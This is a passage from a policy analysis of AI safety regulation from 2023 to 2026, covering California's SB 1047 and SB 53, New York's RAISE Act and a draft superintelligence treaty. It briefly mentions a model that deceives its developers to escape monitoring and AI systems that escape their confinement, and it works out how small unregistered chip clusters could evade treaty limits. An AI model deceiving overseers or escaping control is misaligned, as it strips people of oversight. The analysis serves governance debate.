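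The four-class test covers acts of government, so it does not apply to the voluntary pause requested of the laboratories. It does apply to the moratorium, which is hard to classify. The moratorium would have limited the freedom of a handful of companies for at least six months if they failed to agree on a pause. The letter named no law under which a government could impose it and nobody who could review it. A temporary ban passed by a legislature would be coercive regulation. A ban ordered by a president would be an emergency power if it relied on an existing emergency statute, and a measure outside ordinary law if there was no such statute. Legislatures seldom pass a new law in a few weeks, so the letter's demand for speed suggested executive action.

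The letter listed gain-of-function research among its precedents for a pause. The United States had paused some of that research by withholding federal grants. AI companies train their models with private money, so a government that wanted them to stop would have had to ban the training.

The Future of Life Institute's *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023) followed on 12 April, with seven recommendations for governments.

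| Recommendation | What it would do | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Audits and certification | Bar the release of general-purpose and other high-impact systems until an accredited outside auditor certifies them | Coercive regulation |
| Access to computing | Make developers complete a risk assessment before they can use large amounts of specialized computing | Coercive regulation |
| National AI agencies | Create regulators that can demand assessments and act on the results | Coercive regulation (an agency that only advised would be routine reform) |
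| Liability | Make developers of general-purpose AI pay for harm even if they were not negligent | Coercive regulation |
| Leaked models | Require hidden marks that identify a stolen copy of a model | Coercive regulation |
| Safety research | Increase public funding | Routine reform |
| AI-generated content | Fund research on tracing where content comes from, and make chatbots disclose that they are not human | Routine reform for the research, coercive regulation for the disclosure |

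The same campaign made an open-ended demand for a moratorium and proposed a list of fairly conventional regulations. Six of the seven recommendations would, at least in part, impose legal duties on companies, and none would require an emergency to take effect. Most had already appeared in a single sentence near the end of the letter. That sentence drew far less attention than the call for a pause.

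The paper also described the pause differently, saying that the institute had asked laboratories to stop until they had protocols ensuring safety beyond a reasonable doubt. Nobody knew how to meet that standard for a system like GPT-4, so such a pause could have lasted many years. The institute conceded that governments might not manage all seven recommendations in six months, but argued that a pause would keep the technology from advancing while they tried.

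There was no pause, and in May the Future of Life Institute wrote in *FLI on a statement on AI risk and next steps* (2023) that competition between developers had if anything intensified. In its September press release, *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation of Advanced AI* (2023), the institute reported that since the letter the European Union had strengthened its draft AI Act, Congress had held hearings and the White House had called emergency meetings. The letter may have contributed, but politicians would probably have taken up the subject anyway, because ChatGPT had reached a mass public only a few months before the letter.

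### Licences and audits

A licensing law for AI could require a company to get a regulator's approval before training a model, before releasing it, or both. Before training there is no model to test, so officials have to judge the company's plans, its security and the amount of computing it intends to use. Before release they can test the model, but by then the company may have used it internally for months, and someone may have stolen it.

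The institute's 2023 paper proposed a rule on computing that would have worked like a licence, though the paper did not use that word for it. Developers then needed thousands of specialized chips, running for months, to train the most advanced models. Few companies make such chips, and governments can count chips more easily than they can track ideas or data. The paper recommended that governments monitor how data centres used their computing, and that sellers of chips and cloud services check their customers' identities. Software built into the chips would alert regulators to any large unauthorized training run. The paper referred readers to a detailed scheme that the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and several employees of the AI company Anthropic had drafted for a British government review in 2022.

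Janjeva, Mulani and colleagues were more cautious in *Strengthening Resilience to AI Risk* (2023), a guide for British policymakers from the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Alan Turing Institute's Centre for Emerging Technology and Security. They preferred direct knowledge of what a model can do to proxies such as size or cost, because future models might learn from less data and money. A licence could depend on computing power, tests of dangerous capabilities, the algorithm's design or the intended use. They expected a full licensing system to take many years, and suggested that the government might first register who was training the most sophisticated language models.

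The guide formally recommended only that ministers "explore" licensing, registration and liability, which is routine reform. It was firmer about critical infrastructure, calling for "red lines" to keep autonomous AI agents out of functions such as the power supply and the nuclear deterrent. That would be coercive regulation for a private electricity company, but routine reform for the armed forces. Shahar Avin of the Cambridge centre co-wrote the guide and had signed the pause letter five months earlier, but the guide does not recommend a pause. Some people both advise ministers and sign open letters, and they ask for less when they write for officials.

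Audits can support a licence or be used without one. Janjeva and colleagues wanted auditors to examine the model, the company's internal procedures and how customers use the product. They also raised the possibility of accrediting auditors. Accreditation matters because companies usually pick and pay their own auditors, which gives the auditors a reason to be lenient.

### Liability

Liability applies after harm occurs. It does not require a regulator to predict which models will be dangerous, because the developer, who knows the most about the system, pays if it misjudges the risk. In its 2023 paper, the institute recommended strict liability, under which a victim has to prove that the system caused the injury but not that the developer was careless. It also recommended "joint and several" liability where a developer had authorized another firm's product. If a medical company built a diagnostic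 tool on a developer's model with its authorization, and the tool injured a patient, the patient could claim the whole sum from either firm.

The hard part of a liability claim is often proving what caused the harm, because outsiders cannot see how a model reached its answer. Janjeva and colleagues pointed to a proposed European directive under which courts would presume the causal link unless the company disproved it. The European Commission abandoned that proposal in 2025.

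Liability is limited as a deterrent to the dangers that most concern existential-risk organizations. A company cannot pay out more than it owns, so its shareholders would lose no more in a disaster that cost ten times its value than in one that just bankrupted it. Compulsory insurance or penalties for near misses could strengthen the deterrent. Liability could not be enforced after human extinction, because no defendants or courts would remain.

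### Reporting incidents

In 2024 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published *AI incident reporting*, in which Shaffer Shane counted more than 10,000 AI safety incidents recorded by news outlets since 2014. He wrote that the British government had no reliable way to learn of new kinds of harm except from the news. He recommended that the government report failures in its own use of AI, ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were, and build a team to investigate incidents, perhaps with a pilot database.

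All three are routine reform, and none would oblige a company to report anything. ITPro's *Concern over AI harms prompts calls for UK incident reporting system* put the request in the run-up to that year's general election, when a new duty on companies would have had to wait for the next Parliament in any case. (By September 2025 the centre was writing about AI emergencies, as Whittaker, in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*, reported.)

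Apollo Research, which tests AI models for behaviour such as deception, produced a much more demanding plan, *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (Ortega, 2025). Ortega began with how to define an incident, because a definition based on what "could plausibly" cause serious harm leaves a company's staff arguing about plausibility. Ortega proposed that before releasing a model, the company should write a "national security case", a structured argument, with evidence, that the model does not pose a grave threat. Any later event that weakened a claim in the document would count as an incident.

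Suppose a company claims that its model cannot help a technically trained person who is not a security expert to intercept and alter the communications of critical infrastructure, then finds the model teaching a user to do this to an electricity substation. Under Ortega's proposal, the company would have to tell a government agency within 24 hours, whether or not the attack worked. Ortega took the deadline from other dangerous industries. American nuclear plants have between one and 24 hours to report incidents, depending on severity, and laboratories have 24 hours to report the escape of a genetically engineered organism.

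He acknowledged that companies would have an incentive to claim as little as possible, since a document with few claims is hard to contradict. He suggested that the agency could review each case before release. But if the agency could delay a release until it was satisfied, it would be running a licensing system, which would be much more burdensome than a reporting rule.

The duty to report is coercive regulation, and so is the power Ortega proposed for the agency to order every relevant company to change its safety procedures once the agency had found the cause of an incident. Between those two stages, the agency would coordinate the emergency response, which after an AI-assisted biological attack might include compulsory social distancing or "other emergency powers". Unlike the other two measures, these powers would come from existing law and would apply to people who had nothing to do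 with AI.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) considers whether a regulator should receive the reports. A company has a reason to describe events narrowly if the body it reports to can fine it. American pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, which does not regulate them, and the aviation industry has learned a lot from those reports. A body like that may hear about more incidents than a regulator would, but it has less power to make companies cooperate. The paper also discusses near misses, which cause no harm but can show where harm is likely.

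Reporting rules work only if someone inside the company notices the problem and is willing to disclose it. Whistleblower protection applies when managers don't want to report it. It bars companies from using contracts to silence staff who go to the authorities, and from punishing them afterwards.

### California's SB 1047

Almost all of these mechanisms appeared in SB 1047, a California bill introduced in 2024 by Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco. Outside groups can formally sponsor bills in California, and three sponsored this one: Encode Justice, a youth organization; Economic Security California Action, which campaigns on economic policy; and the Center for AI Safety Action Fund. The fund is the advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit that exists to reduce large-scale risks from AI, so it counts as an existential-risk organization here.

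The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) covered models whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> arithmetic operations and over $100 million worth of computing. It also covered expensive modified versions of them. Before training such a model, a developer had to:

- protect it against theft and misuse;
- be able to shut down promptly the training and every copy under the developer's control;
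- write a safety protocol that included tests for dangerous capabilities and the conditions for a shutdown, and publish it with only the necessary redactions.

The developer could not release the model, or use it for anything beyond training and testing, if it posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological or nuclear weapon, or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. From 2026 an outside auditor would check compliance every year. Developers had 72 hours to report a safety incident to the state's attorney general. Companies that rented out large computing clusters had to identify customers who bought enough computing power to train a covered model.

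If a violation caused death, injury or damage to property, or imminently threatened public safety, the attorney general could seek a penalty of up to 10 per cent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30 per cent for later violations. If that computing cost $100 million, the maximum penalty would be $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for a later one. Employees and contractors could go to the authorities if they reasonably believed that a model posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, even if their employer had broken no law.

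The bill required no licence. A developer judged for itself whether its model was safe enough, and the state could challenge that judgement later. Under the shutdown clause, the company decided in advance when it would use the shutdown capability. No official had emergency power to force a model offline, and the attorney general would need an injunction from a judge to do so. Under the five questions, the developer's duties are coercive regulation, while the advisory work and the public computing cluster that the bill also proposed are routine reform.

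### The veto

Both houses passed the bill in late August 2024, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he objected that the bill regulated models based on their size. He argued that smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous, so the law could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it would impose strict standards on large models doing trivial work, regardless of whether they were deployed in risky settings. He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence.

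Dark Reading's *Calif. Gov. Vetoes AI Safety Bill Aimed at Big Tech Players* reports that an industry coalition against the bill objected that it would make developers answer for what other people did with their models. The bill gave developers some protection, because it excluded harm to which the model had not materially contributed and harm from information that was already public. But they still had to plan for outsiders who modified the model and removed its safeguards. That duty is manageable for a company that keeps its model on its own servers, but much harder for one that publishes the model for anyone to download, since it cannot recall the copies or control what people do to them.

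In *Senator Wiener Responds to Governor Newsom Vetoing Landmark AI Bill*, a statement from his office, Senator Scott Wiener replied that the governor had criticized the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. He said companies had made admirable promises, but nobody could enforce them. Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund called the veto a gamble with the public's safety, because catastrophic threats might appear quickly. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz answered the point about deployment. He argued that if a law allows unsafe models to exist and only restricts how people use them, it has no way to enforce those restrictions on users, let alone on the models.

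Mowshowitz is right that a law based only on how people use a model does not address stolen models or models that cause harm inside the laboratory. Newsom is also partly right about size. Under the bill, a state agency could have changed the computing threshold from 2027, but the $100 million floor would have stayed and risen with inflation. As training became cheaper, a dangerous model could have cost less than the floor, and the agency would have had no power to cover it. That was a reason to amend the bill or to cover more models, but a weak reason to leave the largest ones without binding rules.

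### SB 53

According to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024), Newsom announced on the day of the veto that he had enlisted leading experts to help the state. Their report became the basis for a second Wiener bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. The group's leaders summed up its approach as "trust but verify" in the California Governor's Office's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025).

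The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations and dropped the cost floor. Its main duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. They must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model, and send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risk and protects whistleblowers. Penalties reach $1 million per violation.

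SB 53 drops the requirements that developers be able to shut a model down and hire an outside auditor. It also drops the customer checks at computing clusters and the ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A company must disclose whether it uses outside assessors, but it doesn't have to use them. It also writes the framework it must follow, so a careless framework is legal as long as the company publishes it and is honest about it. The law is still coercive, since the attorney general can take violators to court, but it mostly compels disclosure.

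SB 53 also defines a reportable incident more narrowly. SB 1047 counted the theft of a model if it demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm, while SB 53 counts theft only if it results in death or injury. SB 53 still covers one kind of near miss, in which a model raises the risk of catastrophe by deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this. By Ortega's standard, the state would learn about many of the most informative events too late or not at all.

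### New York and Washington

New York followed a similar path. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, on condition that legislators amend it. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) quotes her complaint that the original bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity". She had reportedly threatened to veto the bill or replace its text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. The sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, negotiated a compromise that used much of California's text but kept several of his own provisions. Hochul signed the final version on 27 March 2026, and *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its effective date as 1 January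 2027.

The remaining differences are mostly about enforcement. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* describes a new office within the state's Department of Financial Services. The office will make rules, publish a yearly report on AI safety and charge developers fees to cover its costs. Fines go up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Developers have 72 hours to report an incident, the same deadline as in the bill that Newsom vetoed.

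| Scheme | What a developer must report | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed) | Events that demonstrably increase the risk of critical harm, including theft of a model | California's attorney general | 72 hours |
| SB 53 | Certain events that cause death, injury or catastrophic harm, and dangerous deception by a model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days |
| SB 53, if lives are in imminent danger | The same events | A suitable public safety or police agency | 24 hours |
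| RAISE Act | Critical safety incidents | Department of Financial Services | 72 hours |
| Ortega's proposal | Any event that weakens a claim in the national security case | A national agency | 24 hours |

Lima-Strong (2025), in *California Signed A Landmark AI Safety Law. What To Know About SB53*, thought that the Californian law might become a template for other states unless Washington overrode it. Axios reported in *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025) that President Trump had issued an executive order that aimed to override such laws a week before Hochul signed the first version of the RAISE Act. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Congress would have to displace the law by statute, or a court would have to strike it down.

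As of early December 2026, Congress had not agreed on a national standard. Democrats won both houses in November and take control in January 2027, but Trump can veto whatever they pass. Under New York's law, the new state office can accept federal incident-reporting rules in place of its own, according to Davis Polk.

### The demands of September 2026

The Future of Life Institute was meanwhile calling for much more than disclosure. On 24 September 2026, as world leaders discussed AI at the United Nations, its president wrote that every country must "immediately implement and enforce" four measures (Aguirre, 2026, *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race*). One of the four combines two kinds of liability, which the table lists separately.

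| Demand | Class | What remains undecided |
|---|---|---|
| Licences before development and again before release | Coercive regulation | How a company could prove that an unbuilt system will be safe |
| Liability for companies | Coercive regulation | Whether a victim must prove negligence |
| Criminal liability for executives whose systems cause significant harm | Coercive regulation | What the executive must have known or done |
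| A halt to the most dangerous capabilities, especially recursive self-improvement | Coercive regulation if a legislature enacts it | What counts, who decides, and when the halt ends |
| Exclusion from a country's market for companies that cannot meet basic safety requirements | Coercive regulation | Who makes the finding, and whether a company can appeal |

Aguirre wanted the licence to require companies to "guarantee" that their systems are controllable and safe. This is a stricter standard than drug regulators use, since they ask only for evidence that a medicine's benefits outweigh its risks and approve medicines that sometimes kill people. If no developer can guarantee the safety of a very capable system, a licence on those terms would ban building one.

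Criminal liability for executives is the only demand that could send somebody to prison. Many countries already prosecute managers over deaths at work or dangerous products, but they usually have to prove some personal fault. The statement mentions harm but not fault. Jailing executives without proof of fault would depart much further from ordinary criminal justice than jailing them for recklessness.

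Excluding a product from its market is the easiest demand for a single country to meet, since governments already ban the sale of unsafe cars and toys. Exclusion works best for large markets. A company might redesign its product for the European Union but leave a small country, whose residents would lose the product and still be exposed to a disaster that began elsewhere.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems. The halt is aimed at this process, whereas the institute's October 2025 letter was aimed at superintelligence itself. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* reported that the letter had over 50,000 signatories. Programmers at every AI company use AI tools, so a ban would need to distinguish an assistant that corrects an engineer's code from a system that designs its own successor, and there are many stages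 in between. An official who had to draw that line quickly, without a statutory definition, would have a lot of discretion over the whole industry.

Like the moratorium in the pause letter, a halt that begins "immediately" cannot wait for a legislature to vote. Apart from that timing, legislatures could enact all of these demands in the ordinary way, and Aguirre compared them with the rules that other industries follow. The 2026 halt also has no stated duration, whereas the 2023 letter gave a minimum length for its moratorium.

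Four days later, the institute's policy director made a softer proposal in *We must pressure AI companies*. Brakel (2026) asked countries to "put pressure on companies" to limit recursive self-improvement until researchers had found out how to make it safe, though nobody can say when that will be. Pressure could mean a minister's speech, which needs no legal authority, or a threat to withhold contracts, which a company might find hard to challenge in court. Brakel also insisted that governments must not shield AI companies from liability.

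He also asked for more public investment in hardware verification, technology that would let one country check how another was using its AI chips. The idea resembles the chip alerts in the 2023 policy paper, but it is now meant to support an agreement that includes both the United States and China. Neither country is likely to accept limits on AI if it cannot tell whether the other is keeping to them. Funding the research is routine reform, but requiring every large data centre to install the technology would be coercive regulation. The effect on owners would depend on whether the chips revealed only the size of a computation or also its purpose.

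## 2023 to 2026: proposals to ban superintelligence by law and treaty

A licensing system works only if a regulator can tell a safe AI from a dangerous one. Several existential-risk organizations believe nobody can yet do this for superintelligence, so they want governments to ban its development until somebody can. Their proposals grew from a magazine article in 2023 to a 15-article draft treaty in 2025. Much of the treaty copies nuclear and chemical arms control, but it also allows military attacks on countries that never joined.

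### The first proposals

In *Pausing AI developments isn't enough* (2023), published in TIME on 29 March, a week after the pause letter, Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argued that the letter's six-month pause was far too short. He wanted an indefinite, worldwide moratorium on large training runs, with no exceptions for governments or armed forces. Governments would shut down the big clusters of AI chips, track every chip sold, and lower the permitted size of a training run as algorithms improved. If a country outside the agreement built a cluster, he argued, other governments should be willing to destroy it with an air strike. He also wanted nuclear-armed allies to make clear that they were "willing to run some risk of nuclear exchange" to make large training runs less likely.

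The reasoning resembles Bostrom's nanotechnology example from 2002, in which a coalition attacks a country whose research endangers everyone. Bostrom's paper appeared in an academic journal, whereas Yudkowsky's article came up at a White House press briefing. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of the article objected that he was asking governments to commit in advance to pre-emptive strikes, even on nuclear powers. Yudkowsky later clarified that he meant conventional strikes by states enforcing an international agreement, and that he did not want anyone to use nuclear weapons first. But even a conventional strike on a nuclear power's data centre could start a nuclear war, and he had asked governments to accept that risk. The moratorium would be coercive regulation inside the countries that agreed to it, while the air strike would fall outside ordinary law.

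ControlAI's plan of October 2023 relied more on institutions. Andrea Miotti's *Taking control* addressed the governments about to meet at the AI Safety Summit in Britain, and had three main parts:

- A Multinational AGI Consortium, or MAGIC, would be the only body in the world allowed to work on the most advanced AI. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches humans across most tasks.)
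- A global cap would forbid everyone else to train a system with more than 10<sup>24</sup> arithmetic operations, which Miotti described as about the size of ChatGPT.
- Between a lower "danger threshold" and the cap, companies would have to give a regulator evidence that a system was safe before they built it.

Miotti objected to the companies' own safety policies because they let development continue until a test found something dangerous. He wanted the burden of proof reversed, so that developers would have to show a system was safe first, as they do for nuclear reactors. He admitted that AI experts did not know how to show this for an advanced system, so the evidence rule, like the Future of Life Institute's licences, would in practice be a ban.

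The plan also included a "kill switch", arrangements that would let officials quickly halt a training run or withdraw a model from use. Governments would practise every few months, for example by working with OpenAI to take ChatGPT offline for a few minutes. ControlAI later wrote a version of this emergency power into a bill for the United Kingdom. Countries that refused to join MAGIC would face sanctions and restrictions on buying advanced chips.

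Miotti hoped that most major AI powers would sign a treaty within a year of the summit, but none did. The governments at the summit declared that AI could cause catastrophic harm but set no limit on training, so the result fell short of what Miotti had defined in advance as "adequate".

ControlAI's *A Narrow Path* (2024) proposed banning superintelligence for 20 years while governments built institutions to manage it. It also proposed banning AI systems that improve other AI systems, and systems that can escape the environments in which developers confine them.

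The Future of Life Institute's superintelligence statement of October 2025 replaced the fixed period with two conditions. The signatories called for a prohibition that should not be lifted before there is "broad scientific consensus" that development will be safe and controllable, and "strong public buy-in". The statement did not specify who would judge whether scientists agreed, or whether public support would be measured by an opinion poll, a parliamentary vote or a referendum. Omitting these details makes it easier to collect signatures from people who would disagree about them. The public condition partly addresses Cremer and Kemp's complaint that a small field was deciding for everyone, because it gives voters a veto over building superintelligence, though no similar say over whether to impose the ban.

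### The draft agreement of November 2025

A month later, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute supplied the missing detail in a draft treaty for a halt that might last decades. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) conceded that neither the United States nor China was worried enough to sign the treaty, and offered it as a long-term goal. They defined superintelligence as AI capable of planning and carrying out the destruction of humanity. Because nobody can know in advance which training run would produce such a system, the draft treats any unauthorized run above its limits as an attempt to build one.

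Article III puts an Executive Council in charge, which at first consists only of the United States and China and makes decisions by consensus. A technical body under a director-general runs the system from day to day. If waiting would create a security risk, the director-general can immediately change the limits on training, chips and research, but the change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it. Thirty days is also the maximum life of emergency regulations under the Civil Contingencies Act. The council can also amend the whole agreement without a vote by the other members (Article XIV).

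Article IV regulates AI training according to how much computation it uses. Developers need no permission for training runs below 10<sup>22</sup> operations. Between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup>, they must open their code and data to inspection, use only techniques on an approved list, and wait for written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Training above 10<sup>24</sup> is illegal, with exceptions for purposes such as medicine and self-driving cars. A separate limit of 10<sup>23</sup> covers further training of existing models, because the public has already downloaded many large ones that can't be withdrawn.

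These limits are very low by current standards. The ban begins at a hundredth of the training-run size at which California's SB 53 starts to require disclosure, and between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ban's threshold by mid-2025. Scher and colleagues chose the figure partly because algorithms keep improving, so a training run of a given size will produce a more capable model next year than it does now.

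Articles V to VII concern the chips. Within 120 days, governments would have to find, register and open to inspection every cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100s, a common type of AI chip. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals own that many. Owners would keep their chips but might have to move them to a monitored building and use them remotely. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory and check that registered ones were running existing models rather than training new ones. If inspectors could not confirm this, the owner would have to switch the chips off.

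### How long an unregistered cluster would need

The limit of 16 chips is meant to make illegal training on unregistered hardware too slow to be worthwhile. The draft's own figures make it possible to check this with a simple formula:

training time = threshold ÷ (chips × operations per second × utilization)

Utilization is the share of a chip's theoretical speed that a training run achieves in practice. Scher and colleagues assume 50 per cent. They also assume 8-bit arithmetic, which is less precise than the 16-bit arithmetic in the draft's definition of an H100 but twice as fast, at about 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. Reaching the lowest threshold would therefore take 10<sup>22</sup> ÷ (16 × 1.98 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.5), or about 630,000 seconds. The table shows the results for the largest cluster that nobody has to register.

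| Limit | Operations | Time with 8-bit arithmetic | Time with 16-bit arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval and monitoring begin | 10<sup>22</sup> | 7.3 days | 14.6 days |
| Ban on further training of an existing model | 10<sup>23</sup> | 73 days | 146 days |
| Ban on training a new model | 10<sup>24</sup> | 2 years | 4 years |

A group with 16 chips would need at least two years to break the main ban. The limit on existing models is much weaker, because the same group could download a powerful model and exceed the limit in ten or eleven weeks.

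A richer violator could buy more chips. Finishing a run of 10<sup>24</sup> operations in 30 days would take about 390 H100s, worth roughly $12 million at the 2025 price. Scher and colleagues expect governments to find clusters of 10,000 chips fairly easily, are unsure about 1,000, and think clusters below 100 could be quite difficult to find. Governments might therefore miss a cluster of 390, and sales records and informers would matter more than satellites in finding it.

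Better algorithms would weaken the limit faster. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability has fallen threefold each year. If that continued for three years, a model that now takes 16 chips two years to train would take them 27 days. The hardware limits therefore could not last unless research was limited too.

### Research, inspections, withdrawal and force

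Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, help developers train models outside monitored buildings, or improve AI chips. The technical body would prohibit some of this work and supervise the rest. For prohibited topics, countries would also have to stop people from funding, publishing or teaching the research. Work on specific applications, such as diagnosing disease or discovering drugs, would remain legal if it did not advance general abilities.

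Under Article IX, each country would set up an agency to keep in touch with researchers in neighbouring fields and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, monitor where they worked and place auditors inside some organizations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff and that the main conferences attract about 70,000 people. In a footnote, they suggest that governments might treat deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity. The Global Priorities Project had considered a similar proposal in 2017 and decided against recommending it.

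Article X allows short-notice inspections of places where a country suspects cheating. A country would have to admit inspectors within 24 hours of the council's decision. But the council decides by consensus, so either the United States or China could veto an inspection of its own territory. To address this, the draft relies on each also watching the other with its own satellites, intercepted communications and other intelligence. Article X also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum.

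A country may leave the treaty with 12 months' notice (Article XV). During that year it must give up or disable its registered chips and its equipment for making advanced ones. After leaving, it can still face attack if it tries to build superintelligence.

Article XII lets a country take "Protective Actions" against a violator, including cyberattacks, seizing chips, and using military force to destroy them. The country must have credible evidence that someone is developing superintelligence or is about to. Except in an emergency, it must first try sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. It must publicly explain its target, act proportionately, minimize harm to civilians, and stop when the danger has passed. It may not annex territory or overthrow a government. Other members promise not to retaliate.

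These conditions are much more detailed than anything in Yudkowsky's article or Bostrom's 2002 paper. But the attacker still judges the evidence, and the council reviews the attack only afterwards. Since the council needs consensus, the United States and China could each block a finding against itself, while a smaller country could not.

### How much of this is ordinary arms control

Scher and colleagues list precedents for every article, but caution that a precedent shows only that governments can adopt a measure, not that the measure will work. The table pairs the main provisions with their closest precedents and applies the four-class test.

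| Provision | Closest precedent | Class |
|---|---|---|
| Caps on training | A 1974 treaty that limited American and Soviet underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons | Coercive regulation |
| Registering and inspecting chips | START I, which required the United States and the Soviet Union to declare missile sites and admit inspectors | Coercive regulation |
| Rule changes by the director-general for 30 days | The Chemical Weapons Convention's simpler procedure for technical changes | Emergency power |
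| Bans on research | American secrecy laws for nuclear science and patents | Coercive regulation |
| Giving up chips on withdrawal | None that goes as far | Coercive regulation, backed by the threat of force |
| Attacks on a member that breaks the agreement | UN sanctions and weapons inspections in Iraq, followed by American and British bombing in 1998 | Emergency power, if its prior consent makes them lawful |
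| Attacks on a country outside it | Israeli and American air strikes on Iranian nuclear sites in 2025 | Measure outside ordinary law |

Declarations and inspections are routine treaty practice. The International Atomic Energy Agency monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, and inspectors made hundreds of visits in the first few years of START I. Companies accept similar oversight under domestic law, and each American nuclear power plant has two resident government inspectors. Caps below existing levels also have a precedent in the naval treaty of 1922, under which the major powers scrapped dozens of warships.

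The precedents for a research ban are weaker because they are mostly national laws or voluntary agreements. Since 1946, the United States has treated much information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone, including a private researcher, produces it. Courts have not settled whether this violates the constitutional right to free speech, because the government dropped the leading case in 1979 before the Supreme Court could rule. In 1975 biologists at a conference in Asilomar, California, agreed to avoid certain dangerous experiments with DNA, but no treaty obliged them to. There are also far more people doing AI research than there were designing nuclear weapons in 1946, and much of their research is already public.

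The case for attacking non-members is even weaker. A treaty normally binds only the countries that join it. The UN Charter, which overrides other treaties, allows a state to use force in self-defence against an armed attack or with the Security Council's authorization. Scher and colleagues argue that superintelligence could act so quickly that self-defence might require striking first. Some governments have claimed such a right against threats they considered imminent, but few lawyers would call a training run an armed attack. The strikes on Iran show that powerful states sometimes bomb facilities they fear, but they don't show that doing so is legal.

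Scher and colleagues defend writing the attacks into the treaty because a clear threat deters better than a vague one, and because a written clause can include limits. The argument has some merit, since governments that feared extinction might attack even without the clause. But the clause would also make an attack easier to justify. Schmelzle argues that appeals to human survival weaken the protection that sovereignty gives a country, and the signatories would have agreed to this weakening in advance.

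An appendix to the plan sketches a more gradual route that starts with a joint American and Chinese declaration, followed by secure communication lines between officials and advance notice of large training runs. These early steps are routine reforms that governments could take without agreeing to the rest.

### Objections to a ban

Many objections concern concentrated power. The agreement would give two governments, one of them a one-party state, joint control over a major technology and a reason to monitor scientists across the world. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the danger but think the present course is worse. They argue that if a company built superintelligence and managed to control it, between one and ten people might hold unmatched economic and military power, with little public oversight. This comparison is fair if superintelligence is near and controllable. If it is still distant,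 governments would monitor scientists for decades to prevent a danger that better institutions might have handled. Scher and colleagues also leave the domestic safeguards against abuse mostly to later work.

A ban would also sacrifice benefits. People could continue to use existing models, and companies could develop narrow tools for medicine or industry, but general-purpose AI would largely stop improving. Scher and colleagues accept this loss, arguing that even a 10 per cent chance of extinction is intolerable. Experts disagree about the figure. In a 2023 survey of researchers who publish at leading AI conferences, 38 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI outperformed people at every task, while the majority thought the chance was lower. The case for giving up decades of progress weakens as the estimate falls, though even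 a 1 per cent chance of extinction would justify giving up a great deal to prevent it.

Critics also doubt that governments could verify the agreement. Inspecting hardware is feasible, but checking how people use it is harder. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that it was not obvious that existing models could do much to help create superintelligence, so inspectors could concentrate on training. They warned that once AI could do a substantial share of the research itself, the agreement would also have to control what existing models did, which would be more invasive. By September 2026 the Future of Life Institute was demanding a halt to that kind of research by AI, so the draft may already need stronger controls. The agreement would also fail if someone found a way to build superintelligence with few chips.

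Scribner (2026), in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*, describes a "prisoner's dilemma" in which everybody would benefit from a joint slowdown but anyone who slows down alone falls behind. Scher and colleagues agree that a ban in one country would achieve little. They estimated that a Chinese company would catch up about six months into an American pause, and that someone elsewhere would catch up perhaps a couple of years into a joint American and Chinese halt. Their proposed agreement is therefore global and relies on inspection instead of trust.

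In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating. If superintelligence would kill everyone, including the people who built it, a government that understood this would have no reason to cheat on a ban, but one that expected to control the system and dominate its rivals would have a strong reason to. Whether governments cheat therefore depends mainly on what their leaders believe about the technology. Inspections can catch a government that cheats, but they can't convince its leaders that building superintelligence would be fatal.

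### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

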